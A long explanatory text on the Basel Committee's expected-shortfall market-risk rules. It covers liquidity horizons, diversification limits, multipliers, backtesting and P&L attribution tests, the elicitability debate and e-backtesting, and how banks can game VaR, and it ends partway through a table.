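$T$ is the base period of ten days, and $LH_1$ to $LH_5$ are the five horizons. $\mathrm{ES}_T(P)$ is the ten-day ES of the portfolio $P$ when all risk factors move. $\mathrm{ES}_T(P,j)$ is the ten-day ES when only the factors with a horizon of at least $LH_j$ move. Each of the three ES figures in the stress formula includes this adjustment.

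Suppose a bank has a ten-day ES of 100 when all its risk factors move. It is 60 for the factors that need at least 20 days, 40 for those that need at least 40 days, and still 40 for those that need at least 60 days. No factor needs 120 days. Then

$$\mathrm{ES}=\sqrt{100^2+60^2\cdot\tfrac{10}{10}+40^2\cdot\tfrac{20}{10}+40^2\cdot\tfrac{20}{10}}=\sqrt{20{,}000}\approx 141$$

Each term covers a different period. In the first ten days, the bank is exposed to all its risks. It then sells or hedges what it can, so between days 10 and 20 it can lose money only on the remaining risks, whose ES is 60. From day 20 to day 60, it is exposed only to the slowest risks. The bank squares the terms, adds them as it would for independent risks, and takes the square root of the sum. If every risk factor had a 60-day horizon, the result would be $100\times\sqrt{6}$, or about 245.

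The scaling treats price changes in successive periods as independent. In a crisis, prices can fall for weeks, and losses then grow faster than the square root of time. The original method would have captured such a slide if the data contained one, so the Committee gave up some realism for an estimate that banks could calculate. In the 2014 trial, the liquidity adjustment multiplied the ten-day ES of the most diversified portfolio by 1.5 for the median bank, though individual results ranged from no increase to a factor of 3.4.

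### The limit on diversification

A bank can use its own estimates of how prices move together within each of five classes of risk: interest rates, shares, exchange rates, commodities and credit spreads. The Committee limits the benefit it can claim from diversification between the classes. The bank calculates its ES twice, once for the whole portfolio with its own correlations, and once by adding up separate figures for the five classes. The result is a weighted average:

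$$\mathrm{IMCC}=\rho\,\mathrm{IMCC}(C)+(1-\rho)\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathrm{IMCC}(C_i),\qquad \rho=0.5$$

IMCC is the "internally modelled capital charge". $\mathrm{IMCC}(C)$ is the stressed, liquidity-adjusted ES of the whole portfolio, and $\mathrm{IMCC}(C_i)$ is the same calculation when only the factors in class $i$ move. The two uncorrelated desks in the previous section had an ES of 10 million dollars each and about 14 million together. If one desk trades shares and the other currencies, the charge is about 17 million, halfway between 14 million and the sum of 20 million, so the bank gets half of the diversification benefit its model calculates.

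The Committee had considered prescribing the correlations between classes. Assuming high correlations is cautious for a portfolio of loans, because more borrowers then default together. But a trading book also contains short positions, which gain when prices fall, and a high correlation between a long and a short position makes the hedge look more effective and the risk smaller. The same correlation could therefore be cautious for one bank and lenient for another. The average avoids this problem because the sum of the ES figures for each class is never smaller than the ES of the whole portfolio.

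VaR would not guarantee this. In the first section, two independent positions each had a VaR of zero but a combined VaR of 1,000. If one position were in shares and the other in commodities, the half-and-half rule would reduce the combined figure from 1,000 to 500. This part of the rule is safe with ES because ES is subadditive.

The main drawback is that the rule charges banks for risks they have actually hedged between classes. If a position in one class exactly offsets a position in another, and each has an ES of 10 million on its own, the bank has no net risk from the pair but still faces a charge of 10 million. This gives banks less reason to keep such hedges, which the Committee accepted because hedges had failed in the crisis.

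In the 2014 trial, the limit on diversification between risk classes also made banks' results differ more, because errors in their models for different classes offset each other less. For the most diversified portfolio, 75% of banks were within 50% of the median with full diversification, compared with about 70% with no diversification between classes. The Basel Committee called this "collateral damage", which is fair for such a small difference. A bank could also need to calculate up to 63 separate ES figures a day, so the Committee lets banks update the ratio between the undiversified and diversified figures weekly.

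### The multiplier

The last step resembles the 1996 rule. Leaving aside a separate charge for risk factors with too few observed prices to model, the requirement for price movements on day $t$ is

$$C_t=\max\left\{\mathrm{IMCC}_{t-1},\; m\cdot\frac{1}{60}\sum_{i=1}^{60}\mathrm{IMCC}_{t-i}\right\},\qquad m\ge 1.5$$

The minimum multiplier has fallen from 3 to 1.5. A bank whose losses exceed its VaR too often can have up to 0.5 added.

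The next table shows what each step of the new rules contributes for the bank from the earlier sections, which has a ten-day VaR of about 32 million dollars and a stressed VaR twice as high. Under the 2009 rules, its requirement was about 285 million. The calculation assumes normally distributed losses and uses the median results of the 2014 trial for liquidity and diversification. In that trial, full diversification reduced the ES by 35%, so allowing only half of that reduction raises the fully diversified figure by about 27%.

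| Step | Result (millions of dollars) |
|---|---:|
| Stressed ten-day 99% VaR | 63.2 |
| Replace it with 97.5% ES | 63.6 |
| Apply liquidity horizons (× 1.5) | 95 |
| Limit diversification (× 1.27) | 121 |
| Apply the minimum multiplier (× 1.5) | 182 |

Switching from VaR to ES adds less than half a million to the estimate. The liquidity horizons add about 32 million and the limit on diversification about 26 million. The final figure is still about a third below the requirement under the 2009 rules, mainly because the multiplier is half as large. With a multiplier of 3, the final figure would be 363 million.

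The Basel Committee's November 2015 report on real portfolios supports the same conclusion. With the existing multiplier of 3, the ES calculation would raise the median bank's modelled capital for price movements by 26%. With a multiplier of 1, it would reduce that capital by 58%. These figures imply a reduction of about 37% with a multiplier of 1.5. But the study did not include the limit on diversification, and it covered default risk separately, so the total requirement would fall by much less.

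A multiplier lower than 3 has some justification, because the stress period and the longer horizons now allow directly for some of the model weaknesses that the multiplier was meant to cover in 1996. Keeping it at 3 would have covered some of the same risks twice. This doesn't show that 1.5 is the right number, though. The industry associations had asked for 1, and the choice between 1, 1.5 and 2 depends on how much capital the Committee thinks banks should have, which the confidence level alone doesn't determine.

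### Why default risk still uses VaR

The Basel Committee did not adopt ES for every risk. Banks must use a separate model for losses when the issuer of a bond or share defaults, and this model's charge is a VaR. In 2013 the Committee proposed a 99.9% confidence level over one year, to match the treatment of loans in the banking book. This also gave banks less reason to move positions between the banking and trading books. The Committee considered a 99.9% ES but feared it "might be too unstable".

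The final rule keeps this choice. Each week, banks must simulate which issuers default over a one-year horizon and calculate the 99.9% VaR. The simulation must include correlations between defaults, estimated from at least ten years of data that include a period of stress. Banks must assume that every issuer has at least a 0.03% chance of defaulting within a year. The bank then adds the result to the ES charge, with no credit for diversification between the two.

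The Committee's worry about instability is understandable, because if a bank simulates 100,000 possible years, only 100 are in the worst 0.1%, and a few enormous losses among them can move the average a lot. Running more simulations reduces this noise, but it can't make up for the shortage of data on how likely several large issuers are to default together, which also affects the average.

VaR avoids some of the instability by ignoring the size of losses beyond its threshold, which was the Committee's main objection to VaR elsewhere. Suppose a bank holds bonds worth 100 million dollars from each of three issuers. Each issuer has an independent 0.03% chance of defaulting, and its bonds become worthless if it does. The chance of at least one default is just under 0.09%, so the 99.9% VaR is zero, while the 99.9% ES is 90 million dollars. Adding a fourth such issuer raises the chance of a default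 to about 0.12% and the VaR to 100 million dollars. VaR changes more smoothly for large portfolios with hundreds of issuers, but for a concentrated portfolio of strong issuers the charge can miss the default risk completely.

Losses should exceed a correct 99.9% annual VaR only once in a thousand years, so the Basel Committee accepts that standard backtesting, which compares estimates with later losses, isn't possible. It tells banks to rely more on indirect methods, such as stress tests and checks of how the result changes when the assumptions change. These tests must go beyond events that have already happened. The rule for ordinary price movements uses less extreme probabilities and shorter periods, for which banks have some data.

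### How much capital the reform required

The Committee estimated the effect of the reform several times, comparing each version with the 2009 rules. The results depended on the version, the banks included and the type of average used. In the table, the weighted average gives larger banks more influence.

| Estimate | Median change in market risk capital | Weighted average change |
|---|---:|---:|
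| November 2015, draft rules | +18% | +74% |
| January 2016, rules as issued | +22% | +40% |
| January 2019, revised rules | +16% | +22% |

The 2015 average was high partly because of one bank. Without it, the increase was 39% instead of 74%, and a third of the banks would have had lower requirements than before. The second row comes from the Basel Committee's (2016) press release announcing the new standard.

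Another measure of the effect is market risk's share of risk-weighted assets. These are the total of a bank's exposures, each scaled by its risk, and banks must have capital equal to a percentage of that total. In its 2019 explanatory note, the Basel Committee reported that for a sample of 37 banks, the share was 4.4% under the 2009 rules. It would have been 7.2% under the 2016 rules and 5.3% under the 2019 revision, so the revision removed about two-thirds of the increase under the 2016 rules.

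Little of that reduction came from the ES calculation, which the Committee left almost unchanged. It relaxed the treatment of risk factors with too few observed prices. It also cut the standardised approach's charges by 30% for general interest rate risk and 50% for exchange rate risk, partly because the approach had overstated some risks. The Committee said it aimed to keep the overall level of standardised requirements "broadly consistent with the Committee's original expectation".

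The 2019 estimates are rough. Few banks had systems that could do the full calculation, so for the hard-to-model risk factors the Committee replaced each bank's own figure with the median and reduced it by 60%, its guess at the effect of the new rules. It also assumed that no trading desk would lose permission to use its model. Even so, the spread between banks is too wide for poor data to explain entirely. Market risk requirements would have fallen by 19% or more at a quarter of banks and risen by at least 58% at another quarter.

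For the median bank with an internal model, the increase was only 5%. That is measured from the 2009 rules, which had already tripled the requirement in the example above, so it may look small beside the crisis losses, which reached six times some banks' trading book capital. The ES reform mostly changed which positions and which banks need the capital.

### How accurately banks can estimate expected shortfall

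The disagreement in the previous section about whether ES is more stable than VaR depends partly on the confidence levels. Hull and White cite Yamai and Yoshiba (2002), who compared the two measures at the same confidence level. The estimates were about equally accurate for normally distributed losses, but VaR was more accurate when large losses were more common. Hull and White point out that the Basel rule uses a lower confidence level for ES than for VaR, which should somewhat improve the accuracy of ES estimates.

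The table shows how much this helps. It gives the typical error of each estimate, as a percentage of the true value, for a bank with 250 independent observations. The errors come from standard statistical formulas, which are only approximate for so small a sample.

| Distribution of losses | Error of 99% VaR | Error of 97.5% ES |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal | 10% | 9% |
| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 19% | 20% |
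| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 23% | 29% |

With normally distributed losses, ES is slightly more accurate than VaR because it averages about six observations, while VaR depends only on the third-worst loss. The Basel Committee made the same point in 2014. As large losses become more frequent, ES loses this advantage and then becomes less accurate than VaR. If the worst loss in the data were 40 million dollars instead of 20 million, VaR would stay the same, but ES would rise by 20 million divided by 6.25, or 3.2 million. *An evaluation of the Basel III market risk proposals* also found ES forecasts more uncertain than VaR forecasts, and described this as the main result of the switch, which hardly changed the size of the forecasts. That conclusion seems too harsh for the 97.5% level, at least on the figures above, where ES and VaR have similar errors unless the tail is very heavy.

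Differences between banks' models may matter more than the choice of measure. In the 2014 trial, banks estimated the risk of the same diversified portfolio. The share of banks whose estimates were more than 25% from the median was 36% for ten-day VaR, 53% for ten-day ES and 65% for stressed VaR. The sample was so small that each bank accounted for about six percentage points, but there is no sign that ES was much worse than the measures it replaced.

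Some of the differences came from how banks handled a fraction. The worst 2.5% of 250 observations is 6.25 observations, so ES is the sum of the six worst losses and a quarter of the seventh, divided by 6.25. Some banks instead averaged the seven worst losses. Others used the midpoint between the average of the six worst and the average of the seven worst. Both methods give a result that is slightly too low.

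The real errors are also larger than those in the table, because the observations aren't independent. The final rule still allows ten-day periods to overlap, so a year of stress data contains only about 25 separate ten-day periods, and one terrible day can appear in ten of the 250 scenarios. The six worst losses may all come from the same fortnight in 2008. The bank reuses that fortnight every day until it changes its stress period, so its ES can look steady from month to month and still be wrong. If its current positions would have done well in those two weeks, its requirement will be too low, and averaging the charge over sixty days won't correct it.

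## How the estimates are checked against trading results

ES determines a bank's capital requirement for price movements, but supervisors check the bank's model by testing its VaR. Each day the bank compares its trading result with a one-day 99% VaR and records an exception if the loss was larger. *In-depth introduction*, a *Risk* article on expected shortfall, reported that some people found this combination odd. The Committee had dropped VaR because it ignores the size of losses beyond the threshold, and a count of exceptions also ignores their size.

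The tested VaR also leaves out most of the steps that determine the size of the ES charge. It covers one day instead of 10 to 120, and it includes neither the limit on diversification nor the multiplier. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* defends the one-day period on the grounds that large banks change their positions so much within a few days that a longer-period result would partly reflect trades made after the model produced its estimate.

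### The bank-wide test

The bank compares its VaR with two versions of each day's profit or loss. The hypothetical version is what the previous evening's positions would have gained or lost at that day's prices. The actual version includes trades made during the day. Both leave out fees and commissions, which could hide trading losses. The VaR calculation treats the portfolio as fixed, so the hypothetical result is the fairer test of it. The actual result can reveal risk that this assumption leaves out. The bank counts exceptions separately for each version and uses the higher count. A day for which it can't produce the figures also counts as an exception.

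A correct 99% model has 2.5 exceptions on average in 250 trading days, which is about a year. The chance that it has five or more is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{250}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{250-k}\approx 10.8\%$$

The Basel Committee sorts the results into three zones. Each exception from the fifth onwards raises the multiplier on the expected shortfall charge, up to a maximum of 2.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance that a correct model has at least this many |
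|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | – |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 10.8% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 4.1% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 1.4% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 0.4% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.03% |

The bank in the previous section had a requirement of 182 million dollars at the minimum multiplier. Five exceptions would raise it to about 206 million, and ten would raise it to about 242 million. In the red zone, the supervisor can also withdraw permission to use the model.

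The test often misses a poor model. If the VaR is so low that losses exceed it on 2% of days instead of 1%, the bank still has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. The chance is 12.8% at 3% of days and 2.7% at 4%. Moving the start of the amber zone from five exceptions to seven would reduce the chance of flagging an accurate model from 10.8% to 1.4%, but a model with exceptions on 3% of days would then pass 37.5% of the time. Because no single cut-off makes both errors rare, the Basel Committee chose an intermediate zone where the bank faces a higher capital requirement and can try to explain its exceptions.

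The steps in the multiplier are meant to bring a poor model back up to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the VaR covers only 98% of days. If losses are normally distributed, the 99% VaR is 1.13 times the 98% VaR, so the base multiplier of 1.5 rises to 1.70. The Committee says the steps were also influenced by its concern that large losses are more common than a normal distribution implies, but nearly all the multipliers match the normal calculation to within 0.01. For a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, five exceptions would require a multiplier of about 1.87.

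An exception count also leaves out timing. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (Emmer, Kratz and Tasche, 2013) describes a result by Christoffersen that VaR forecasts are valid only if exceptions occur with the right frequency and independently of each other. The Basel test checks only the frequency, so a bank with four exceptions in one week of a market crash, and none in the rest of the year, stays in the green zone. A bank with no exceptions for years, like UBS before 2007, also stays in the green zone.

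### Tests of individual desks

The Committee now has supervisors approve models for each trading desk separately, so they can reject one desk's model without moving the whole bank to the standardised approach. Each desk compares its daily results with a 99% VaR and a 97.5% VaR, calculated from the latest twelve months of prices. A desk loses permission to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions at 99% or more than 30 at 97.5%.

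A correct model would average 2.5 exceptions a year at the 99% level and 6.25 at the 97.5% level, so both limits are nearly five times the expected number. A desk with a correct model will almost never fail. But the Committee's probabilities imply that a desk whose losses exceed its 99% VaR on 3% of days stays within the limit of 12 about 96% of the time. Even a desk whose losses exceed the VaR on 5% of days has a slightly better than even chance of staying within the limit. One reason to set such loose limits is that a bank can have many desks. If five exceptions were enough to fail a desk, a bank with 50 desks and correct models would see about five fail each year by chance.

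A desk with a bad model can also pass a backtest because its markets were quiet. The Committee therefore added a second test, called profit and loss attribution, which doesn't depend on large losses. Banks often value the same positions in two systems. The traders' system prices each position in detail, while the risk model has to revalue the portfolio under hundreds of scenarios, so it may use simpler formulas or fewer risk factors. For each of the last 250 days, the desk compares the hypothetical profit or loss from the traders' system with the risk model's figure for the same positions. Both calculations use price changes that have already happened, so any difference comes from the model's shortcuts.

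The Basel Committee requires banks to calculate two statistics. For the Spearman correlation, the bank ranks the 250 days from worst to best in each system and calculates the correlation between the two sets of ranks, which is 1 if the order is identical. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the bank calculates the share of days in each system with a result at or below a given profit or loss. The statistic is the largest difference between the two shares across all possible amounts.

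| Zone | Spearman correlation | KS statistic | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | and below 0.09 | Desk uses its model |
| Amber | All other results | | Desk uses its model and pays a surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70 | or above 0.12 | Desk moves to the standardised approach |

Suppose a risk model shows exactly half of each day's true profit or loss. It ranks the days correctly, so the correlation is 1, but for normally distributed results the KS statistic is about 0.16, which puts the desk in the red zone. If the model instead produces the right set of profits and losses on the wrong days, the KS statistic is zero, but the error shows up in the correlation.

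A desk can pass every test even if its model has smaller errors. If the model shows 80% of each day's profit or loss, the KS statistic is about 0.05, and the desk will usually be in the green zone. Its VaR will also be a fifth too low, so losses will exceed the 99% VaR on about 3% of days. The desk will still pass its backtest about 95% of the time.

The attribution test is harder to pass for well-hedged desks. Suppose a desk's daily results have a standard deviation of 10 million dollars, and the model's errors are independent of those results and have a standard deviation of 2 million. The Spearman correlation is then about 0.98. If the desk hedges enough to cut the standard deviation of its results by 80%, to 2 million, and the model's errors stay the same, the correlation falls to about 0.69 and the desk moves from the green zone to the red.

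The 2016 version of the test had no amber zone, so a desk that narrowly failed could no longer use its model, and its capital requirement could jump. As banks prepared for the rules, the Basel Committee found that the test's design was causing serious difficulties. In 2019 it added the amber zone and replaced the test's statistics with the current pair, which it expected to separate good models from bad ones better.

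The current rules also allow for differences unrelated to the model's quality. If the two systems take prices from different data providers or at different times of day, the bank may use the traders' data in the risk model for this test. It may not put the risk model's data into the traders' system, because that would hide the model's errors by bringing the traders' figures closer to the model's.

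### Why expected shortfall is hard to score

The Committee could have required a backtest of ES itself, but when it proposed the measure, some experts doubted that a proper one existed. Their doubts drew on Gneiting (2009), published in a journal in 2011. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* deals with the general problem of penalizing a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome.

Suppose the losses on three days are 1, 2 and 9, and one forecaster predicts 2 every day while another predicts 4. Under absolute error, the first forecaster's total penalty is 1 + 0 + 7 = 8 and the second's is 3 + 2 + 5 = 10. Under squared error, the totals are 50 and 38, so the second forecaster does better. The median loss, 2, minimises absolute error, and the mean loss, 4, minimises squared error. A quantity is elicitable if there is a penalty whose average is lowest only when the forecast equals the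 quantity's true value.

A useless forecast can score better than an informed one if the wrong error measure is used. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared a forecaster who knew the true mean for each day with one who always forecast 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. But the constant forecast had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because absolute error favours forecasts near the median, which was well below the mean.

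VaR is elicitable, meaning that forecasts can be scored so that a bank gets the lowest average penalty by reporting its true VaR. For a 99% VaR, the penalty can be 99 points for each dollar by which the loss exceeds the forecast and 1 point for each dollar by which it falls short. Raising the forecast by a dollar then removes 99 points on days when the loss is higher and adds 1 point on all other days. The two effects balance when the loss exceeds the forecast on 1% of days, which is true when the forecast equals the 99% VaR.

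Gneiting proved that no such penalty exists for ES, and an example shows why. A bank faces two kinds of day: on one it loses exactly 100 million dollars, and on the other it loses 200 million with probability 1.25% and otherwise nothing. The 97.5% ES is 100 million on both, so if a suitable penalty existed, 100 million would be the best forecast for each. It would also be the best forecast if a coin toss decided the kind of day and the bank had to forecast before the toss, because it would be best whichever way the coin landed. But the ES before the toss is 125 million, because the worst 2.5% of outcomes now consist of 0.625% in which the bank loses 200 million and 1.875% in which it loses 100 million.

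*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) explains that without a suitable penalty, a regulator can't tell which of two competing forecasts is better by comparing their errors. Gneiting thought the result might partly explain why so few researchers had evaluated ES forecasts. The mathematician Embrechts had criticised the Committee's use of VaR in 2001, but in 2013 he argued that it should keep VaR. In *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant*, Risk reported his objection that ES can't be properly backtested and so fails a key criterion of the Committee's proposals.

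### Tests that use the size of losses

Acerbi and Székely replied in *Risk* in 2014 that elicitability matters for comparing forecasts but not for testing a single one. To test one model, a supervisor only needs a statistic whose behaviour is known when the model is correct. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting accepted this point in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (2015), so Gneiting no longer treated his own result as an obstacle to this kind of test.

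Acerbi and Székely proposed tests that use the losses directly. One adds up all daily losses that exceed the 97.5% VaR. If the model is correct and the ES is 10 million dollars, the total over 250 days should average 6.25 × 10 = 62.5 million. If the total is instead 95 million, the tester simulates many years of losses from the bank's model to see how often chance produces a total at least that large. With normally distributed losses, the total has a standard deviation of about 40% of its average, or 25 million, so a correct model would produce 95 million or more in roughly one year out of ten. If the bank's ES were 10% too low and its VaR correct, the total would average about 11% more than forecast, which is small compared with the 40% variation from chance.

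Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, found a way to compare models as well. They proved that ES is elicitable together with VaR, under mild conditions. In the coin-toss example, both kinds of day have an ES of 100 million, but the 97.5% VaR is 100 million on one and zero on the other. A bank that has to report both numbers would therefore make different forecasts for the two days, and the contradiction disappears. With losses as positive numbers, one of their penalties for a VaR forecast $V$, an ES forecast $E$ and a loss $L$ is

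$$S=\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{L\ge V\}-(1-c)\bigr)(L-V)+e^{-E}\left[\frac{\max(L-V,0)}{1-c}-(E-V)-1\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{L\ge V\}$ is 1 if the loss is at least $V$ and 0 otherwise. The first term is the VaR penalty described above, in a general form. Once $V$ is correct, the average of the second term is lowest when $E$ equals $V$ plus the average excess loss divided by $1-c$, which is the ES.

With this penalty, a supervisor can compare the bank's model with a benchmark. Fissler and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples of 250 days, in which each day's return depended partly on a signal that only one of two models used. When the bank had the informed model, it was in the green zone about 89% of the time in the Basel VaR test, 94% in an ordinary ES test and 87% in the new comparison of VaR and ES forecasts. When the bank had the uninformed model and the benchmark used the signal, the bank's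 model still passed the ordinary tests, and only a comparison shows that the bank is ignoring useful information. Losses exceed the uninformed model's 99% VaR on exactly 1% of days, so it passes the Basel test as often as the better model.

Fissler and colleagues also suggested reversing the burden of proof, so that a bank could use its own model only after showing that the model beats the benchmark, much as a drug company may have to show that a new medicine works better than an existing one. That would give banks a good reason to improve their models. But a regulator would have to build a benchmark that forecasts VaR and ES every day, because the standardised approach produces only a capital charge. The regulator would also have to choose among many valid penalties, which can rank two imperfect models differently.

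Emmer and colleagues propose a simpler method, replacing ES with the average of four VaRs and backtesting each one. For a 97.5% ES, the confidence levels are 97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375%. A correct model averages 6.25, 4.7, 3.1 and 1.6 exceptions at these levels in 250 days. The Committee's use of two VaR levels for trading desks is a variant of this idea.

The main weakness is again in the far tail. The average of the four VaRs is about 6% below the true ES for normally distributed losses, and about 19% below it for a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. All four tests also ignore how far a loss exceeds the highest VaR. Emmer and colleagues recommend inspecting the largest losses individually, which they say is necessary anyway to separate data errors from real losses. This is sensible, but it relies on a supervisor's judgement for the part of the tail that led the Committee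 to adopt ES.

### Betting against the bank's forecast

Most tests of ES are designed for a fixed number of days. If a supervisor checks the result every day and acts the first time it looks bad, the chance of wrongly accusing a bank rises well above the test's stated error rate. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) adds that many of these tests rely on restrictive assumptions or reach their stated error rate only in large samples.

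Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2022), in *E-backtesting*, developed a test that avoids these problems by treating it as a series of bets. The supervisor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and each day bets a fraction $\lambda_t$ of it that the bank's ES is too low. With $V_t$ and $E_t$ as the bank's forecasts, the stake $M_t$ changes according to

$$e_t=\frac{\max(L_t-V_t,0)}{(1-c)(E_t-V_t)},\qquad M_t=M_{t-1}(1-\lambda_t+\lambda_t e_t)$$

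The denominator is the average excess loss that the bank's two forecasts imply. If both forecasts are correct, $e_t$ averages 1 and the supervisor can't expect to make money. If the ES is too low, the average is above 1 and the stake tends to grow, provided the bets are not too large. When the forecasts are correct, the chance that the stake ever reaches 10 is at most 10%, however long and however often the supervisor checks.

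Suppose a bank reports a 97.5% VaR of 8 million dollars and an ES of 10 million, and the supervisor starts with a stake of 1 and bets 1% of it each day. On a day without an exception, the stake shrinks by 1%. A loss of 10 million gives $e_t=40$ and multiplies the stake by 1.39, while a loss of 12 million gives $e_t=80$ and multiplies it by 1.79. After 250 days with six losses of 10 million, the stake is about 0.6. With six losses of 12 million, it is 2.8. With nine, it is about 17, which is strong evidence against the bank's estimates. The final stake depends on how far losses exceed VaR, which an exception count does not measure.

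This method also requires a correct VaR. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (Wang and Yu, 2026) shows that any error in the VaR raises the average of $e_t$ above 1 when the ES is exactly right. A bank with an accurate ES could therefore fail because of an honest mistake in its VaR. A bank can't hide an understated ES by misreporting its VaR, however, because the test keeps its power whatever VaR the bank reports (*Hypothesis testing with e-values*, 2024). It can pass more easily by overstating its ES, but then it needs more capital.

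Wang and Yu's own method doesn't need VaR forecasts. It checks every VaR that fits a standard model of changing volatility and raises the alarm only if the stake would have reached the threshold for all of them. They compared several tests on 1,000 simulated histories with independent losses, in which the bank reported an ES 10% below the true value. The table shows how often each test detected the understatement, with a threshold that allows false alarms at most 10% of the time, though this limit is only approximate for the regression test. The first row uses the true VaR.

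| Test | Losses | 250 days | 500 days | 1,000 days |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Betting, with VaR | Normal | 10% | 32% | 67% |
| Betting, without VaR | Normal | 11% | 32% | 60% |
| Regression on a fixed sample | Normal | 20% | 58% | 85% |
| Betting, with VaR | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Betting, without VaR | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| Regression on a fixed sample | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2% | 9% | 21% |

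When large losses are common, a bank could understate its expected shortfall (ES) by 10% for four years with little risk of discovery. But the betting tests raised false alarms at most 2% of the time when the reported ES was correct, and a supervisor could detect more understatements by lowering the threshold for an alarm.

The Basel count of VaR exceptions isn't much stronger than a backtest of ES when held to a similar standard. With a cut-off of seven exceptions in 250 days, a correct model fails 1.4% of the time. A VaR that is 10% too low fails about 17% of the time with normal losses and 5% with the heavier-tailed distribution. The Committee's actual cut-off of five raises these figures to about 47% and 24%, but only by also failing a correct model 10.8% of the time. Embrechts was right that a backtest of ES is weak, but the comparison suggests that scarce data is a bigger obstacle than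 ES's lack of elicitability.

### Six observations a year

Only about six of a year's 250 trading days fall in the 2.5% tail that ES measures, and no choice of statistic can increase that number. Even if a supervisor knew the true VaR exactly, the number of losses beyond it would typically vary by two or three from year to year. To collect 100 tail losses, a bank would need 4,000 trading days, or sixteen years, during which its positions and markets would change greatly. Emmer and colleagues consider ES the best of the measures they compared, but acknowledge that it needs a much longer sample than VaR for the same level of certainty.

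The shortage is worse for the number that sets capital, because it estimates losses in a crisis. For the earlier portfolio, whose daily standard deviation rises from 1 million dollars to 4 million in a crisis, the one-day 99% VaR rises from 2.3 million to 9.3 million. Today's trading results can show whether 2.3 million is about right, but not whether the crisis figure should be 9 million or 14 million, because the bank will almost never lose that much in a day in normal markets. The backtest and the attribution test can therefore find errors in the bank's valuations and its choice of risk factors, but they leave the stress period and the liquidity horizons almost untested.

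A new crisis would supply some of the missing observations. It would also produce many exceptions at once, even at banks whose models had been reasonable. Those exceptions could push the banks' trading desks onto the standardised approach when capital was already scarce. The Basel Committee therefore lets supervisors keep desks on their internal models in "the most extraordinary, systemic circumstances", provided the banks update the models for the new conditions as quickly as practicable.

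## How banks exploit the risk measure

Backtests and attribution tests can reveal errors in a bank's model, but not whether the errors are deliberate. A lower risk estimate reduces the capital a bank must hold, so the bank has a reason to understate its risk when capital is short, or to choose the model that gives the lowest estimate. Even with an accurate model, it can also reduce its requirement by rearranging its trades so that the measure misses the losses, or by moving positions to a part of the bank with lighter rules.

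Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from VaR, because few banks have yet used ES to set their capital. The law firm Simpson Thacher noted on Columbia Law School's blog that US regulators were still proposing changes to their capital rules in March 2026. Claims about what banks will do under ES are therefore mostly predictions.

### Moving losses past the cut-off

A bank with a VaR limit can lower its measured risk by making its worst losses rarer and larger. *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Daníelsson, 2001) describes how to do this with two options. The bank buys one with a strike price just inside the VaR it wants to report and sells another with a strike price just beyond its current VaR. This lowers the reported VaR, but it also lowers the bank's expected profit and raises its risk of a very large loss.

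Two simple insurance contracts have much the same effect. Suppose a portfolio loses 20 million dollars with probability 1.5%, loses 30 million with probability 0.5%, and otherwise loses nothing. Its 99% VaR is 20 million. The bank buys insurance that pays 20 million in the first case, which costs 0.3 million if the price equals the expected payout. It raises the 0.3 million by selling insurance that pays 60 million in the second case. The VaR is now zero, but the worst possible loss has tripled to 90 million.

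A trader can end up with such a portfolio without trying to deceive anyone. Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), worked out what an ordinary risk-averse trader would do under a VaR limit. Protection against the worst outcomes costs the most per percentage point of probability, and the limit lets the trader ignore a fixed share of outcomes. The trader therefore insures against moderate losses and leaves the worst outcomes uninsured.

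Under the assumptions behind the paper's charts, a trader who starts the year with 100 million dollars and faces no limit has about a 28% chance of ending it with less than 90 million. Capping that chance at 1% prevents most losses of that size, but in exchange the trader accepts less in every other outcome, including the worst. The average loss in the worst 1% of cases therefore rises from about 60 million to about 65 million.

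Other models give milder results. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added price jumps to the market and found that the trader then insures more fully, which eases the problem. In a paper published by the BIS, Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg found that traders with VaR limits tend to make markets calmer but in some cases make extreme losses more likely. Basak and Shapiro's trader also has to meet the limit only at the end of the period, whereas banks recalculate VaR as they trade. In earlier work, that recalculation made VaR limits more effective.

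All these papers calculate what a rational trader would do. They support the Committee's claim that VaR encouraged banks to take risks of rare, very large losses, but they don't show how many banks did so.

### What expected shortfall repairs

Daníelsson thought that a measure like ES would make his manoeuvre impossible. He is right in the insurance example, where the 97.5% ES is 18 million dollars both before and after the two trades, because ES includes the larger payout as well as the smaller one.

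Basak and Shapiro also found that a limit on expected losses works better than a VaR limit. Under it, the trader in their model buys some protection against the worst outcomes and loses less in them than with no limit. But their limit covers all losses below a fixed level of wealth and weights them by market prices, while ES covers a fixed share of outcomes without that weighting, so the result is encouraging for ES but doesn't prove that ES works.

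The insurance example also assumed that the bank sold its insurance for the expected payout, but buyers usually pay more than that for protection against disasters. Suppose a bank sells a contract that pays $1 billion if an event with a 0.01% probability occurs, so the expected payout is $0.1 million. The table shows how the bank's risk depends on the price, in millions of dollars and ignoring interest.

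| Price as a multiple of expected payout | Premium received | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 3.9 |
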